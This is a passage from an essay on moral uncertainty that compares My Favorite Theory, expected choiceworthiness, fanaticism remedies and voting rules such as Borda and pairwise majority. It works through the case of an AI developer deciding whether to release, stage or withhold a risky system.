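Other philosophers think that an organization's confidence in each ethical theory should usually play no part in the decision, which also rules out My Favorite Theory. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, holds that what people ought to do depends on the true moral theory and their beliefs about the non-moral facts. On this view, a developer that is unsure whether its model could help someone build a weapon should take precautions. But if it knows what the model can do and is unsure only whether imposing the danger is wrong, it should do whatever is actually right, regardless of its doubts.

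Harman argues that sincerely believing a false moral view does not excuse someone for acting on it. She contrasts moral beliefs with factual ones. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it is poison. She is not to blame, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs excused people in the same way, anyone certain of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it. Harman's counterexample is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Max knows that his victims are innocent, and Harman thinks that is enough to make him blameworthy.

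Harman extends the argument to people who give a false view only some credence. In her example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some speeches about the place of women, he has a 10% credence that teaching her would be seriously wrong. If the supposed wrong were serious enough, a rule that weighs credences by stakes would require him to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her anyway and that his daughter could reasonably resent him if he refused.

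Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, agrees about Bob but still thinks moral uncertainty matters. In his version, a moral claim's weight depends on how probable it is, not on how confident someone is in it, and he puts the probability of the claim about women at roughly zero. A theory would then gain no weight in a release decision merely because the executives believed it. But Sepielli says his estimate expresses his own credence, so board members who disagree about ethics would probably disagree about these probabilities too.

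Hedden (2016) argues in *Does mite make right?* that we need a theory of factual uncertainty partly because some facts are out of reach even in principle. He denies that this reason applies to moral truths, because they are accessible in principle. But access in principle is little help to a board that must decide next month. Mathematical truths are also accessible in principle, yet an engineer who relies on an unproved one still has good reason to leave a safety margin. Harman herself stresses that many people think hard about ethics and still get it wrong.

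A third argument concerns motives. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) describes Martha, who wants a steak and is almost certain, correctly, that eating meat is permissible. Her only reason to order tofu would be a desire to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turned out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson regards this desire as a fetish, because he thinks good people care about honesty, fairness and the welfare of others, not about rightness as such. He compares Martha to a man who plays video games with friends instead of visiting an art gallery, despite a slight worry that "higher" pleasures contribute more to welfare. Weatherson thinks it would be perverse for the man to go to the gallery only because of that worry.

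Weatherson would respect the motive of an employee who opposes a release out of concern for bystanders. He also allows that people may act on the risk that their conduct is cowardly or takes unfair advantage of others. The concerns behind the risk-rights view are often concrete in this way, so his argument allows for them more than it first appears to. His argument is also about personal character, and a board can adopt a procedure for reconciling its members' views even if every member cares only about patients and bystanders.

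Sepielli argues that people need to know what would count as their best attempt to do what they have reason to do. They can't work this out from the instruction to follow the true theory if they don't know which theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues likewise ask which option a rational and morally conscientious person with the decision-maker's beliefs would prefer. If every theory that person takes seriously forbids one option and permits another, something counts against the forbidden option even if it is right. Sepielli adds that following such guidance doesn't necessarily excuse a person from blame, so Max could make his best attempt and still be blameworthy.

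Weatherson answers that the search for guidance never ends, because people also disagree about how to handle moral uncertainty, and someone torn between two rules for handling it would need a third to choose between them. Every theorist must eventually impose a standard that a sincere person might reject, and Weatherson would prefer a standard about what is truly valuable. No rule can remove all doubt, then, but one may still help people who disagree about ethics and can agree on a procedure.

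### Committing an organization to one framework

Weatherson discusses a case from the philosopher Dan Moller in which the dean of a medical school asks a ten-member ethics committee about two research plans. All ten members consider plan B permissible, but four consider plan A a moral catastrophe. Plan A would save the dean a little paperwork, but Moller thinks that choosing it would be wrong because of the moral risk. Weatherson agrees that the dean shouldn't choose plan A for convenience, but for different reasons. A dean has a duty to reflect the school's policies, and the four members may know of some harm that the dean has overlooked. If everyone knew the same facts and the four objected only because they were committed Kantians, Weatherson thinks the dean could ignore them.

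An organization can adopt one ethical framework as policy by writing it into its charter or mission. Suppose the developer's charter requires it to maximize the expected welfare of people now alive. Its staff could disagree about ethics and still agree that the charter calls for full release. Unlike My Favorite Theory, the charter would require the same decision even if the staff's credences in ethical theories changed.

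A charter that commits the organization to one theory makes its decisions more predictable. Under My Favorite Theory, if the credence in the present-welfare view fell from 0.40 to 0.37 and the credence in the risk-rights view rose from 0.35 to 0.38, the decision would jump from full release to withholding. Hospitals and regulators could hardly plan around reversals caused by such small changes of opinion. A charter prevents these reversals and gives the staff less reason to argue over credences before every release, but only if it is specific. A mission to benefit humanity doesn't settle whether future generations count, and the present-welfare and long-term views disagree about the release because they answer that question differently.

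A charter that commits the organization to one theory makes it worse at correcting moral errors. The developer has a combined credence of 0.60 in views on which full release is the worst option. If one of them is correct, the developer will repeat the mistake with each similar system, however good the arguments against full release become. Gustafsson's objection to keeping to an initial plan also applies, because the founders' decision overrides the judgment of people who may have learned more since. An organization can at least answer that employees, donors and customers have relied on its charter, which gives the founding decision some continuing authority.

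An amendment procedure could restore some ability to correct errors. The charter might let the organization change its ethical framework after a two-thirds vote and a year's delay. New moral arguments could then affect later releases without the organization having to reconsider its framework before each one. But it would still have to apply the old framework to any release made during that year, including an irreversible one.

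## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The rule that Gustafsson came to prefer to My Favorite Theory, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), handles doubt about ethics the way Jill handles doubt about her drugs. If *C*ᵢ is the credence in theory *i* and *CW*ᵢ(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* on that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of *A* is

*C*₁ × *CW*₁(*A*) + *C*₂ × *CW*₂(*A*) + … + *C*ₙ × *CW*ₙ(*A*).

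The organization then chooses the option with the highest total. In the release case the totals are:

- Full release: 0.40 × 100 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 40
- Staged release: 0.40 × 80 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.25 × 70 = 70.5
- Withhold: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 60

Staged release has the highest expected choiceworthiness, although none of the three views ranks it first. If the risk-rights and long-term views keep their relative weights, it stays ahead for any credence in the present-welfare view between about 31% and 76%. Two board members whose credences in that view are 35% and 60% therefore don't need to agree on a figure to decide on this release. Staged release's score on the risk-rights view could also fall from 60 to 30 before withholding tied with it. The board members would still need to settle any sharp disagreement about how well vetted access protects bystanders.

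### The arguments for averaging

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the rule for cases in which the theories are cardinal and share a scale. It illustrates its argument from stakes with a doctor who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the human a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee a welfare of 100, and half a dose would give either of them 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the dose therefore has an expected value of 73.5, the average of 49 and 98, while giving it all to either patient has an expected value of 50.

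Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both theories, so the doctor can be certain that it is not the best act. But either alternative risks a very serious wrong. MacAskill and Ord conclude that a rule must be mistaken if it always selects an option that is best according to some theory.

The example is persuasive partly because both theories value Anne's welfare at the same rate, so it is obvious how to put them on one scale. The present-welfare and risk-rights views have no such common measure in the release case, since neither implies how many cured patients would make up for exposing one bystander to danger without consent. The argument shows that a board should take account of the stakes if it can compare them, but not that it can compare them.

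Their other main argument is that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. Moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, but the same is true of the thousandth digit of π. Someone who has not worked out that digit should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is 7. People also may not know which kind of uncertainty they have. MacAskill and Ord imagine a woman who is sure it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she might have to put a lot of effort into working out which kind she had before deciding what to eat.

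A review board could face the same situation with consent. Whether a hospital's patients have accepted a risk depends on what they understood, a factual question, and on how much understanding consent requires, a moral one. It would be odd if the board had to separate these questions before it could act.

The parallel with ordinary gambles supports using the plain average only if that is the right way to handle such gambles. If a risk-averse formula turned out to be right instead, MacAskill and Ord would accept it for ethical theories too. The parallel is weakest on whether ethical theories share a scale at all, which is where the defenders of My Favorite Theory attack it.

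The last part of the case is that rival rules fail. One rival, My Favorite Option, selects whatever is most likely to be right. It would withhold the system in the release case, with a probability of 0.60, and dividing a view into several versions would not change that. Its weakness appears over a series of choices. Suppose a board scores four release plans on three theories, using numbers from MacAskill and Ord:

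| Theory | Credence | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.33 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T2 | 0.33 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| T3 | 0.34 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the board has adopted plan A. It switches to plan B when offered the choice, because B is better according to two of the three theories. It then moves from B to C and from C to D for the same reason. Each change looks reasonable, but D is worse than A according to all three theories. Under MEC, plans A, B, C and D score 3.00, 2.68, 2.32 and 2.00, so the board keeps plan A.

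This is a good reason to reject My Favorite Option, but ruling out two alternatives does not show that MEC is correct. Voting and bargaining rules also give weight to every theory, and some do so without a common scale.

### The value of waiting for a better answer

MEC can also help an organization decide whether to postpone a decision while it thinks about ethics. MacAskill and colleagues define the value of moral information as the expected choiceworthiness of the decision made with the information, minus that of the decision made without it. The information can be a fact, an argument or an experience. If the developer in the release case learned which view was right, it would choose the option that view ranks highest, which scores 100. Without that information, its choice has an expected score of 70.5, so perfect moral information is worth up to 29.5 points.

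Information has this kind of value only if it could change the decision. Finding out whether the present-welfare view is right would be worth the full 29.5 points, because the other two views both favor withholding. Finding out which of those two is better would be worth nothing, because staged release would still win, by 68 to 60 if the better one was the risk-rights view and by 74 to 60 if it was the long-term view.

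Real inquiries are unreliable, and their value falls quickly as they become less reliable. MacAskill and colleagues describe a foundation with $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or better conditions for hens. Its leader has 1% credence that the hens' conditions matter morally, in which case spending on the hens would do far more good. Knowing for certain whether they matter would be worth $3.7 million to her. If the majority opinion of philosophers is right 90% of the time, learning that opinion is worth $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% nothing, because she would pay for the nets whatever the philosophers thought.

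Suppose the developer could consult a panel that names the correct view 80% of the time and each of the other views 10% of the time. The developer would follow the panel's advice in every case, and its expected score would rise by 15.5 points, from 70.5 to 86. A panel that was right 60% of the time would add only 4.4 points. If that panel named the present-welfare view, the developer would still choose a staged release.

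Waiting also does harm. Suppose the developer releases nothing during the inquiry, and each month of delay takes 5 points off the present-welfare score of any later release because patients go untreated. With a perfect inquiry, the developer will release the system only if the present-welfare view proves right, so each month of waiting lowers expected choiceworthiness by 0.40 × 5, or 2 points. Waiting for a certain answer would be worthwhile for 14 months but not for 15. For the panel that is right 80% of the time, the limit is between nine and ten months. If the delay also let a careless competitor take the lead, and this took another 5 points a month off the score on the long-term view, the 14 months would fall to nine.

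The developer can also continue the inquiry during a staged release, then expand the release or withdraw it. This makes staged release more attractive than its score of 70.5 suggests, provided that both options remain open. The developer may be unable to withdraw a full release, and cannot withdraw a staged one if someone steals the model's weights. On the risk-rights view, withdrawing the system also does not undo the wrong of having exposed bystanders to risk in the meantime.

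### Demanding theories and absolute prohibitions

Some critics object that MEC requires too much sacrifice. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor, and that refusing is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Hardly anyone can be certain that Singer is mistaken, and everyone agrees that giving is permissible. Giving therefore looks like the safe choice, even for people who doubt his argument.

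MacAskill and Ord reply that this objection counts the same consideration twice. If the sacrifice seems excessive, that is a reason to have less credence in Singer's view, and the calculation already includes that credence. They also deny that giving is morally safe on every theory, because some theories give people more reason to spend the money on themselves or their families. By their estimate, giving $3,400 to the very poor does as much good as saving a child's life. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that sum even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, so 10% credence in Singer's view is enough to require giving. If the credence is below 1%, keeping the money may be appropriate.

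A developer might object to giving up a profitable system because of a view that few of its staff hold. The reply about double counting applies equally well here. The other reply is weaker, since a company has no family to favor and its profits matter morally mostly because of their effect on the people who receive them. Counting self-interest would also imply that anyone who gave up more than the rule required was making a mistake, whereas most people would call that person generous.

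Theories with absolute prohibitions raise a different problem, because they assign no finite score to a forbidden act. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie and has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If a lie scores minus infinity on that theory, Doug must tell the truth and let the ten people die, however small his credence in the theory. Likewise, an absolute version of the risk-rights view would forbid both kinds of release, and even a one-in-a-billion credence in it would make the developer withhold the system. But the developer should also have some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids leaving curable patients to die. Withholding then scores minus infinity too, and the rule can no longer rank the options.

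MacAskill and Ord suggest treating absolute theories as ordinal and counting their rankings with a voting rule, so that their influence depends on the credence we give them. They also point out that Doug could compare the two theories by assuming that a lie is equally bad on both, and that saving lives is only a tiebreaker on the absolute theory. Saving ten lives is then enormously important if utilitarianism is true, so Doug should lie as long as he gives this version of utilitarianism at least 1/99 of the credence he gives the absolute theory. MacAskill and Ord admit that the usual comparison, on which a life has the same value on both theories, seems more natural.

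Many theories of rights need neither solution because they allow exceptions. If a theory forbids killing one person unless doing so would save 10,000 others, the prohibition has a finite weight equal to the value of those 10,000 lives. The risk-rights view in the release case also gives its prohibition a finite weight, since staged release scores 60 on that view. A board member who believes in a prohibition without exceptions could not honestly supply such a number, so the board would need another way to take account of that member's view.

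### The spread of outcomes and undefined averages

MEC doesn't account for how widely an option's possible scores vary. Suppose that on the risk-rights view one release plan is certain to score 60, while another has an equal chance of scoring 25 or 99, an average of 62. Suppose also that this view forbids anything that scores below 50. MEC ranks the second plan higher, even though it has a 50% chance of being forbidden and the first is certain to be permissible. The variation is even larger when several views depend on the same facts. If the safeguards fail, a release scores badly on both the risk-rights and long-term views, but the average doesn't reflect that the two low scores would occur together.

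A defender of the rule can answer that a theory's scores should already include everything that matters according to the theory. If crossing the line at 50 is a serious wrong, an outcome that crosses it should score much less than 25. A board that still cares about the spread could adopt a risk-averse formula, as MacAskill and Ord allow. Either way, the board would have to agree on where the line is and how bad crossing it is.

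In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) makes the more radical argument, from minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, that expected choiceworthiness is undefined. He extends the argument to every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty, so a board could not avoid the objection by switching to another decision rule. A board can always calculate an average over a short list of theories with finite scores, as in the release case, but it must then justify the list and can't claim that the answer takes every possible theory into account.

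### Fanaticism

A theory does not need infinite scores to dominate the average. If it assigns high enough stakes, it can decide the outcome even when its credence is very low, a problem that philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose the developer's credences are 0.50 in the present-welfare view, 0.49 in the risk-rights view and only 0.01 in the long-term view, and that one point on the long-term view is worth *k* points on either of the others. The totals are then:

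- Full release: 50
- Staged release: 69.4 + 0.7*k*
- Withhold: 49 + *k*

When *k* is 1, staged release has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 70.1. Withholding overtakes it once 0.3*k* exceeds 20.4, or when *k* is greater than 68. Above that value, a view that the developer considers 99% likely to be false determines the decision.

A ratio of 68 is small by the standards of the long-term view. The 10 quadrillion possible future people in Häggström's calculation outnumber the 8 billion now alive by more than a million to one. If the stakes were proportional to those numbers, a credence of less than one in a million in the long-term view would be enough for the developer to withhold the system. Equally little credence in a theory on which early release would secure a vast and happy future could instead require full release.

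Some philosophers accept such results. MacAskill and Ord observe that empirical uncertainty raises the same problem, since a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a certain but moderate one. They argue that any solution for empirical uncertainty will also work for moral uncertainty. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) defends choosing a minuscule chance of creating trillions of blissful lives over saving one life for certain. According to *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing*, almost any plausible theory of value, including narrow person-affecting views, leads to fanatical results when combined with expected value. A developer would therefore not avoid the problem by ignoring future generations. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, describes the opposite reaction, that expected value theory seems plainly wrong if it favors a project that will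 almost certainly achieve nothing over one that is sure to save lives.

The comparison with empirical uncertainty shows that MEC shares this problem with a respected method, but it doesn't tell the board what to do. The moral version of the problem is also harder to control in one respect. An engineer who warns of an unlikely disaster can look for evidence of how often such disasters happen, but someone who proposes a moral theory with a million times the usual stakes can raise the figure to a billion without further research. No experiment would show that the theory then deserves correspondingly less credence.

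Another response is to limit the stakes. If the developer counted each long-term point as at most 50 of the others, staged release would win by 104.4 to 99. But at a limit of 70 it would lose, so whoever set the limit would in effect be making the decision. MacAskill and colleagues add that theories with an upper bound on value have strange implications, such as making the importance of saving another life depend on how much good had already happened. Normalization, which adjusts the theories' scores to a common spread, would bring *k* back to about 1 and avoid an arbitrary limit, but it would rule out the possibility that one theory really does involve higher stakes than another.

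The board could also ignore theories with very low credence. MacAskill and Ord reject giving such theories no credence, because a credence of zero means that no argument or evidence could ever change one's mind. The board could instead keep its credences but leave out of the calculation any theory with a credence below, say, 2%. This brings back the problem of counting theories. A long-term view with a credence of 3% would count, but if the staff divided it into three versions with 1% each, all three would drop out. With a cutoff, a tiny change in credence could also take a theory from having no influence to controlling the decision.

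*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) considers limits on value, normalization, risk-averse formulas, and a decision theory based on what people know. Risk aversion is unlikely to help much with a release decision because it reduces the influence of unlikely gains but increases that of unlikely disasters, and disasters are the reason for caution on the long-term view.

### Trimmed averages and medians

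In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) defined the problem mathematically and tested alternatives to MEC. Their example is a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two burning rooms. The right room has one collapsed person. The left room has four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home, so the robot would save two people there on average. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a theory that requires it to help the person in immediate danger, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Weighted by credence, the left room scores −100.99 and the right room −11.98, so the robot chooses the right room, following the theory in which it has only 1% credence.

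The study calls a rule fanatical at level *k* if, whatever theories and options one starts with, it is possible to add theories with a combined credence of at most *k* that change the ranking of the options to the one the added theories would produce alone. Szabo and colleagues proved that MEC is fanatical at every level, however small. This is because a new theory with any credence above zero can score the options so far apart that the differences, even after being multiplied by that credence, exceed anything the other theories can contribute.

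Two proposed replacements for maximizing expected choiceworthiness are a trimmed average and a weighted median. The trimmed average leaves out the theories that give an option its highest and lowest scores, up to a fixed share of credence at each end. If that share is 10%, theories with a combined credence of 10% or less can't dominate the result through extreme scores, but a larger group still can. The weighted median gives each option a score with at most half of the credence above it and at most half below, so theories can't dominate in this way unless their combined credence exceeds one half.

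Both rules solve the fanatical version of the release case, where the long-term view has 1% credence and a very large *k*. A 10% trim removes that view's extreme scores, and staged release then has the highest score, 69.4. The median also selects staged release.

With the original credences, however, the two rules select different options. The 10% trim removes nothing, because every view has more than 10% credence, so staged release still wins with 70.5. Under the median, withholding wins with 100, because views with 60% of the credence give it that score, while staged release scores only 70. Withholding scores 0 on the present-welfare view, but its median would be the same if that score were minus a million. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that under the median, a theory with more than half the credence decides the outcome, however much is at stake on the others. They favor a moderate trim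 as a compromise. That seems the better choice for a release board too, although the board would have to fix the size of the trim and how it divided up the theories before it knew which views those choices would exclude.

### Implementing the rule in software

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built a version of MEC from language models that are small and old by today's standards. They trained three copies of the DeBERTa model on moral judgments, one each for utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties) and virtue ethics. They weighted the copies equally because a survey had found roughly equal support for the three approaches among philosophers. To keep any one copy from dominating, they divided each copy's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, before adding them.

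The combined system agreed with everyday moral judgments 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate copies. This is modest evidence for the rule, because combining imperfect classifiers often cancels some of their errors whatever the subject. Everyday judgment is also a questionable standard for a system meant to correct it when it is wrong. Among other weaknesses in the training data, the utilitarian examples considered only the well-being of the person described, not that of everyone affected.

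Three doctoral students in philosophy then compared the system with Delphi, a model trained directly on common moral opinions. The students agreed with the system on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and with Delphi on 13, too small a difference to mean much. All three thought that neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons for its answers, and critics make a similar complaint about MEC itself. Takeshita and colleagues did not test dilemmas, so the experiment is of little use for judging how the system would handle hard cases, such as whether to release a risky AI system.

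In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) later questioned whether the credences should stay the same for every option. They returned to the firefighting robot, now in a hospital under blockade, where it can save either one patient or a supply of insulin that many others may need. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot can't predict well. They therefore lowered the weight of the utilitarian theory when scoring the option to save the insulin, but not when scoring the option to save the patient.

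With adjustments of this kind, MEC can select an option that every theory ranks lower. In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, two theories score the insulin room 1 and 4 and the patient's room 0 and 3, so both score the insulin room higher. But the theories' weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room. The weighted averages are therefore 2.2 and 2.61, and the robot goes to the patient's room. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They see this as a sign that rules for combining theories need to account for context.

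A developer can handle unreliable forecasts more simply. If it can't predict the benefits of a full release, it faces empirical uncertainty, so it can lower that option's score on the theories that depend on the forecast. This uncertainty gives it no reason to think those theories are less likely to be true. If it keeps the same credences for every option, MEC will never select a release plan that is worse than another according to every theory the developer considers.

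## Letting the theories vote

MEC works only when every ethical theory scores the options on a shared scale, and some theories only rank them. On Kant's theory, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt it makes sense to ask which difference is larger. Other theories score the options but provide no way to compare their scores with another theory's. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, but neither implies that the stakes are higher on its view than on the other's. The philosopher Edward Gracely concluded that an uncertain person should follow the theory most likely to be right.

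MacAskill and colleagues, building on MacAskill's 2016 article, reply that elections present the same problem. Nobody can reliably compare how strongly different voters feel, but a voting rule can find a compromise just from how they rank the options. The authors therefore treat each theory as a voter whose vote counts in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it.

All three views in the release case are cardinal, so a vote on rankings throws information away, and MacAskill and colleagues would not use one there. Voting becomes relevant if the board decides that it cannot defend the scores and trusts only the rankings. The present-welfare view, with a credence of 0.40, ranks full release first, staged release second and withholding last. The other two views, with a combined credence of 0.60, reverse that order. Three voting rules then give these results:

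| Option | Credence that it is best | Pairwise contests won | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.40 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Staged release | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Withhold | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 |

My Favorite Option, which uses only the first column, again selects withholding. Pairwise majority compares two options at a time, and one option beats another if the theories that rank it higher have more total credence. Withholding beats each of the others by 0.60 to 0.40. Under the Borda rule, an option gets one point from each theory for every option that theory ranks lower, and the board weights the points by credence and adds them. Withholding gets two points from theories with 0.60 of the credence, for a score of 1.2.

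Staged release won under MEC because it was a good second choice, scoring 80, 60 and 70 on the three views. The Borda rule gives the same result as MEC would if every view scored the middle option at exactly 50. All three voting rules switch from withholding to full release once the credence in the present-welfare view passes 50%, so two board members with credences of 0.45 and 0.55 would reach opposite extremes. MEC would recommend staged release to both. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) accepts that Borda voting may produce outcomes that many people prefer, but considers forming good credences a larger problem that should be solved first. The release case supports that concern, since a modest disagreement about credences reverses the decision under the voting rules.

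Voting can favor a moderate option. In an invented lockdown decision, van de Poel gives a utilitarian theory a credence of 0.3, a theory of social justice 0.5 and a libertarian theory 0.2. MEC favors a full lockdown, which scores 31, while each alternative scores 26. The Borda rule favors a partial lockdown because the utilitarian theory ranks it first and the other two theories rank it second.

### First places and pairwise contests

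My Favorite Option makes decisions easy to explain. As van de Poel points out, the decision-maker can cite the reasons from the theories that support the option and acknowledge the reasons that the decision overrides. The board could say that it withheld the system because of the danger to bystanders and to the long-term future, and admit that patients would be worse off as a result.

The weakness of My Favorite Option is that it ignores every place in a ranking except the first. MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge, Julia, who is confident that a man accused of murder is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She can also call for a retrial. A theory with 35% of her credence ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. A second, with 34%, ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction. A third, with 31%, ranks acquittal first, then a retrial,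 then conviction. Under My Favorite Option, Julia should convict the man, although theories with 65% of her credence rank conviction last. The Borda rule gives a retrial 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

My Favorite Option is also easy to manipulate by splitting an option. Suppose the board offers two ways of withholding the system. One lasts until the public has consented, which the risk-rights view ranks first, and the other lasts until engineers have a reliable way to shut the system down, which the long-term view ranks first. The 0.60 credence behind withholding then splits into 0.35 and 0.25, and full release wins with 0.40. Under pairwise majority, some form of withholding still wins, because both versions beat full release by 0.60 to 0.40.

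A variant of the rule selects the option most likely to be permissible. If each view permitted every option that scored at least 60, staged release would certainly be permissible. If the threshold were 75, the probability that staged release is permissible would fall to 0.40, and the rule would again select withholding. The decision in this case depends on where the threshold is set, and van de Poel objects that such a threshold is artificial for a theory like utilitarianism.

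Splitting an option into similar versions has little effect on pairwise majority, but the method sometimes produces no winner. Among the four release plans used earlier to test My Favorite Option, B beats A, C beats B, D beats C, and A beats D. Pairwise majority needs a further rule to break this cycle, such as choosing the option whose worst defeat is smallest. The Borda rule selects plan A, with 2.00 points to 1.68 for plan B.

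MacAskill and colleagues reject such repairs because, under them, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a decision that is worse by that theory's standards. They describe Jane, a military commander with four plans for getting aid through enemy territory and credence in five ethical theories. She chooses the plan whose worst defeat is smallest, which is plan D. New arguments then raise her credence in the fifth theory from 1/16 to 1/4, while her credences in the others keep their proportions. The rule now selects plan B, although the fifth theory ranks D above B. A theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin shows that every rule that selects the pairwise winner whenever there is one can go wrong in this way.

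Under the Borda rule, greater credence in a theory cannot move the result to a plan that theory ranks lower. For Jane, the same change of credence moves the result from plan A, which the fifth theory ranks last, to plan D, which it ranks second. This matters to an organization that expects to learn from ethical argument, because its staff need to know that evidence for a view won't count against what that view recommends.

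### Changing the result by changing the menu

Suppose a manager adds a fourth option to the release case, a near-copy of staged release with slightly slower access for hospitals and slightly weaker monitoring. Every view ranks it just below the original. The Borda totals become:

- Staged release: 2.0
- Withhold: 1.8
- Full release: 1.2
- Near-copy: 1.0

Staged release gains one point, because every view ranks it above the copy. Withholding gains 0.6, because the present-welfare view ranks it below the copy. This changes the decision from withholding to staged release, even though the board has learned nothing about the system or about ethics and nobody would choose the copy. If the manager had instead added two slightly worse copies of full release, full release would have won with 2.8 points to withholding's 2.4. Whoever drafts the options can therefore make any of the three win.

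The Borda rule is known for rewarding tactical voting, which does not trouble MacAskill and colleagues because an ethical theory's ranking is fixed by its content. A person who misstates the ranking "deceives only herself". That is true when she decides alone, but in an organization, the manager who writes the list of options may want a particular result and may not be the one who decides.

They address the problem of copies by giving each option a size, or measure, with all the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score on a theory is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. Dividing an option also divides its size. In their example, someone can divert a runaway train onto another track by flicking a switch, then learns that flicking it either left or right will work. If these two versions share the original option's size, the scores stay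 the same.

This works for exact duplicates, which every theory ranks as equal, but it does not solve the release case. Suppose each of the three original options has a size of 1/3, and staged release's share is divided equally between the original and its near-copy. On every view, the options ranked below staged release then have a total size of 1/2, and those ranked above it have a total size of 1/3, so it scores 1/6, or about 0.167. Withholding scores 0.60 × 2/3 − 0.40 × 2/3, or about 0.133. Staged release still wins because ranking above its own near-copy adds to its score. Withholding would win only if the near-copy received less than 40% of the size that the two versions share, and the theories do not determine how to divide it.

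Christian Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the result. MacAskill and colleagues also consider counting all conceivable options, so that the count would not depend on which options the manager has. They tentatively reject this, partly because nobody could work out how many conceivable options are better or worse than a given one.

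A simpler safeguard is to remove any option that every view ranks below another. This eliminates the near-copy, but a more careful manager can get around it by adding two variants of staged release, one that keeps users' records for an extra year and one that keeps them for two. Only the long-term view prefers these variants to the original. It also prefers two extra years to one, while the other views prefer one to two. No version is ranked below another by every view, so the rule removes none of them, and staged release beats withholding by 2.5 to 2.4.

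An organization could still use the idea behind the measure by fixing the main courses of action before anyone drafts the details. It might choose the best version of full release, of restricted release and of withholding, and count each once. In the release case, withholding would then win however many versions of the other two the staff wrote. This convention is workable, but someone could reasonably argue that releasing to hospitals and releasing to software companies are two courses of action, which would change the count.

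### Arrow's theorem

A famous result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 explains why no adjustment removes every defect of this kind. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, restate its conditions for ethical theories:

- No dictatorship: the result does not simply follow a single theory fixed in advance.
- Pareto efficiency: if every theory ranks option A above option B, the rule does not choose B.
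- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule chooses A over B, adding another option does not make it choose B.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all three conditions and also give a consistent result for every possible set of rankings. My Favorite Theory is a dictatorship of the theory with the highest credence. My Favorite Option violates independence in the case of the two versions of withholding, and the Borda rule violates it in the case of the near-copy. Pairwise majority meets the three conditions but doesn't always give a consistent result, and the repairs that break its cycles violate independence. The theorem doesn't apply to MEC because MEC uses comparable scores. Adding the near-copy would leave staged release at 70.5 and withholding at 60.

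Giving up independence may be less of a loss than it seems. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that the condition is too strict for elections because it prevents a rule from considering how strongly people prefer one candidate to another. If a voter ranks five candidates between A and B, for example, that is some evidence of a strong preference. Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only one that satisfies a weaker version of the condition together with several standard conditions.

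The argument is weaker for ethical theories. The near-copy ranks between staged release and withholding on the present-welfare view, but it is there only because a manager wrote another proposal. Some theories may also rank options without any strength of preference to detect. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) lists moral uncertainty as a possible use for purely ordinal methods because moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal".

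### Does the Borda rule compare theories after all?

Van de Poel argues that the Borda rule only seems to avoid comparing theories. The rule adds the points an option gets from different theories, which treats those points as comparable. Without that assumption, it could not produce a total or a decision.

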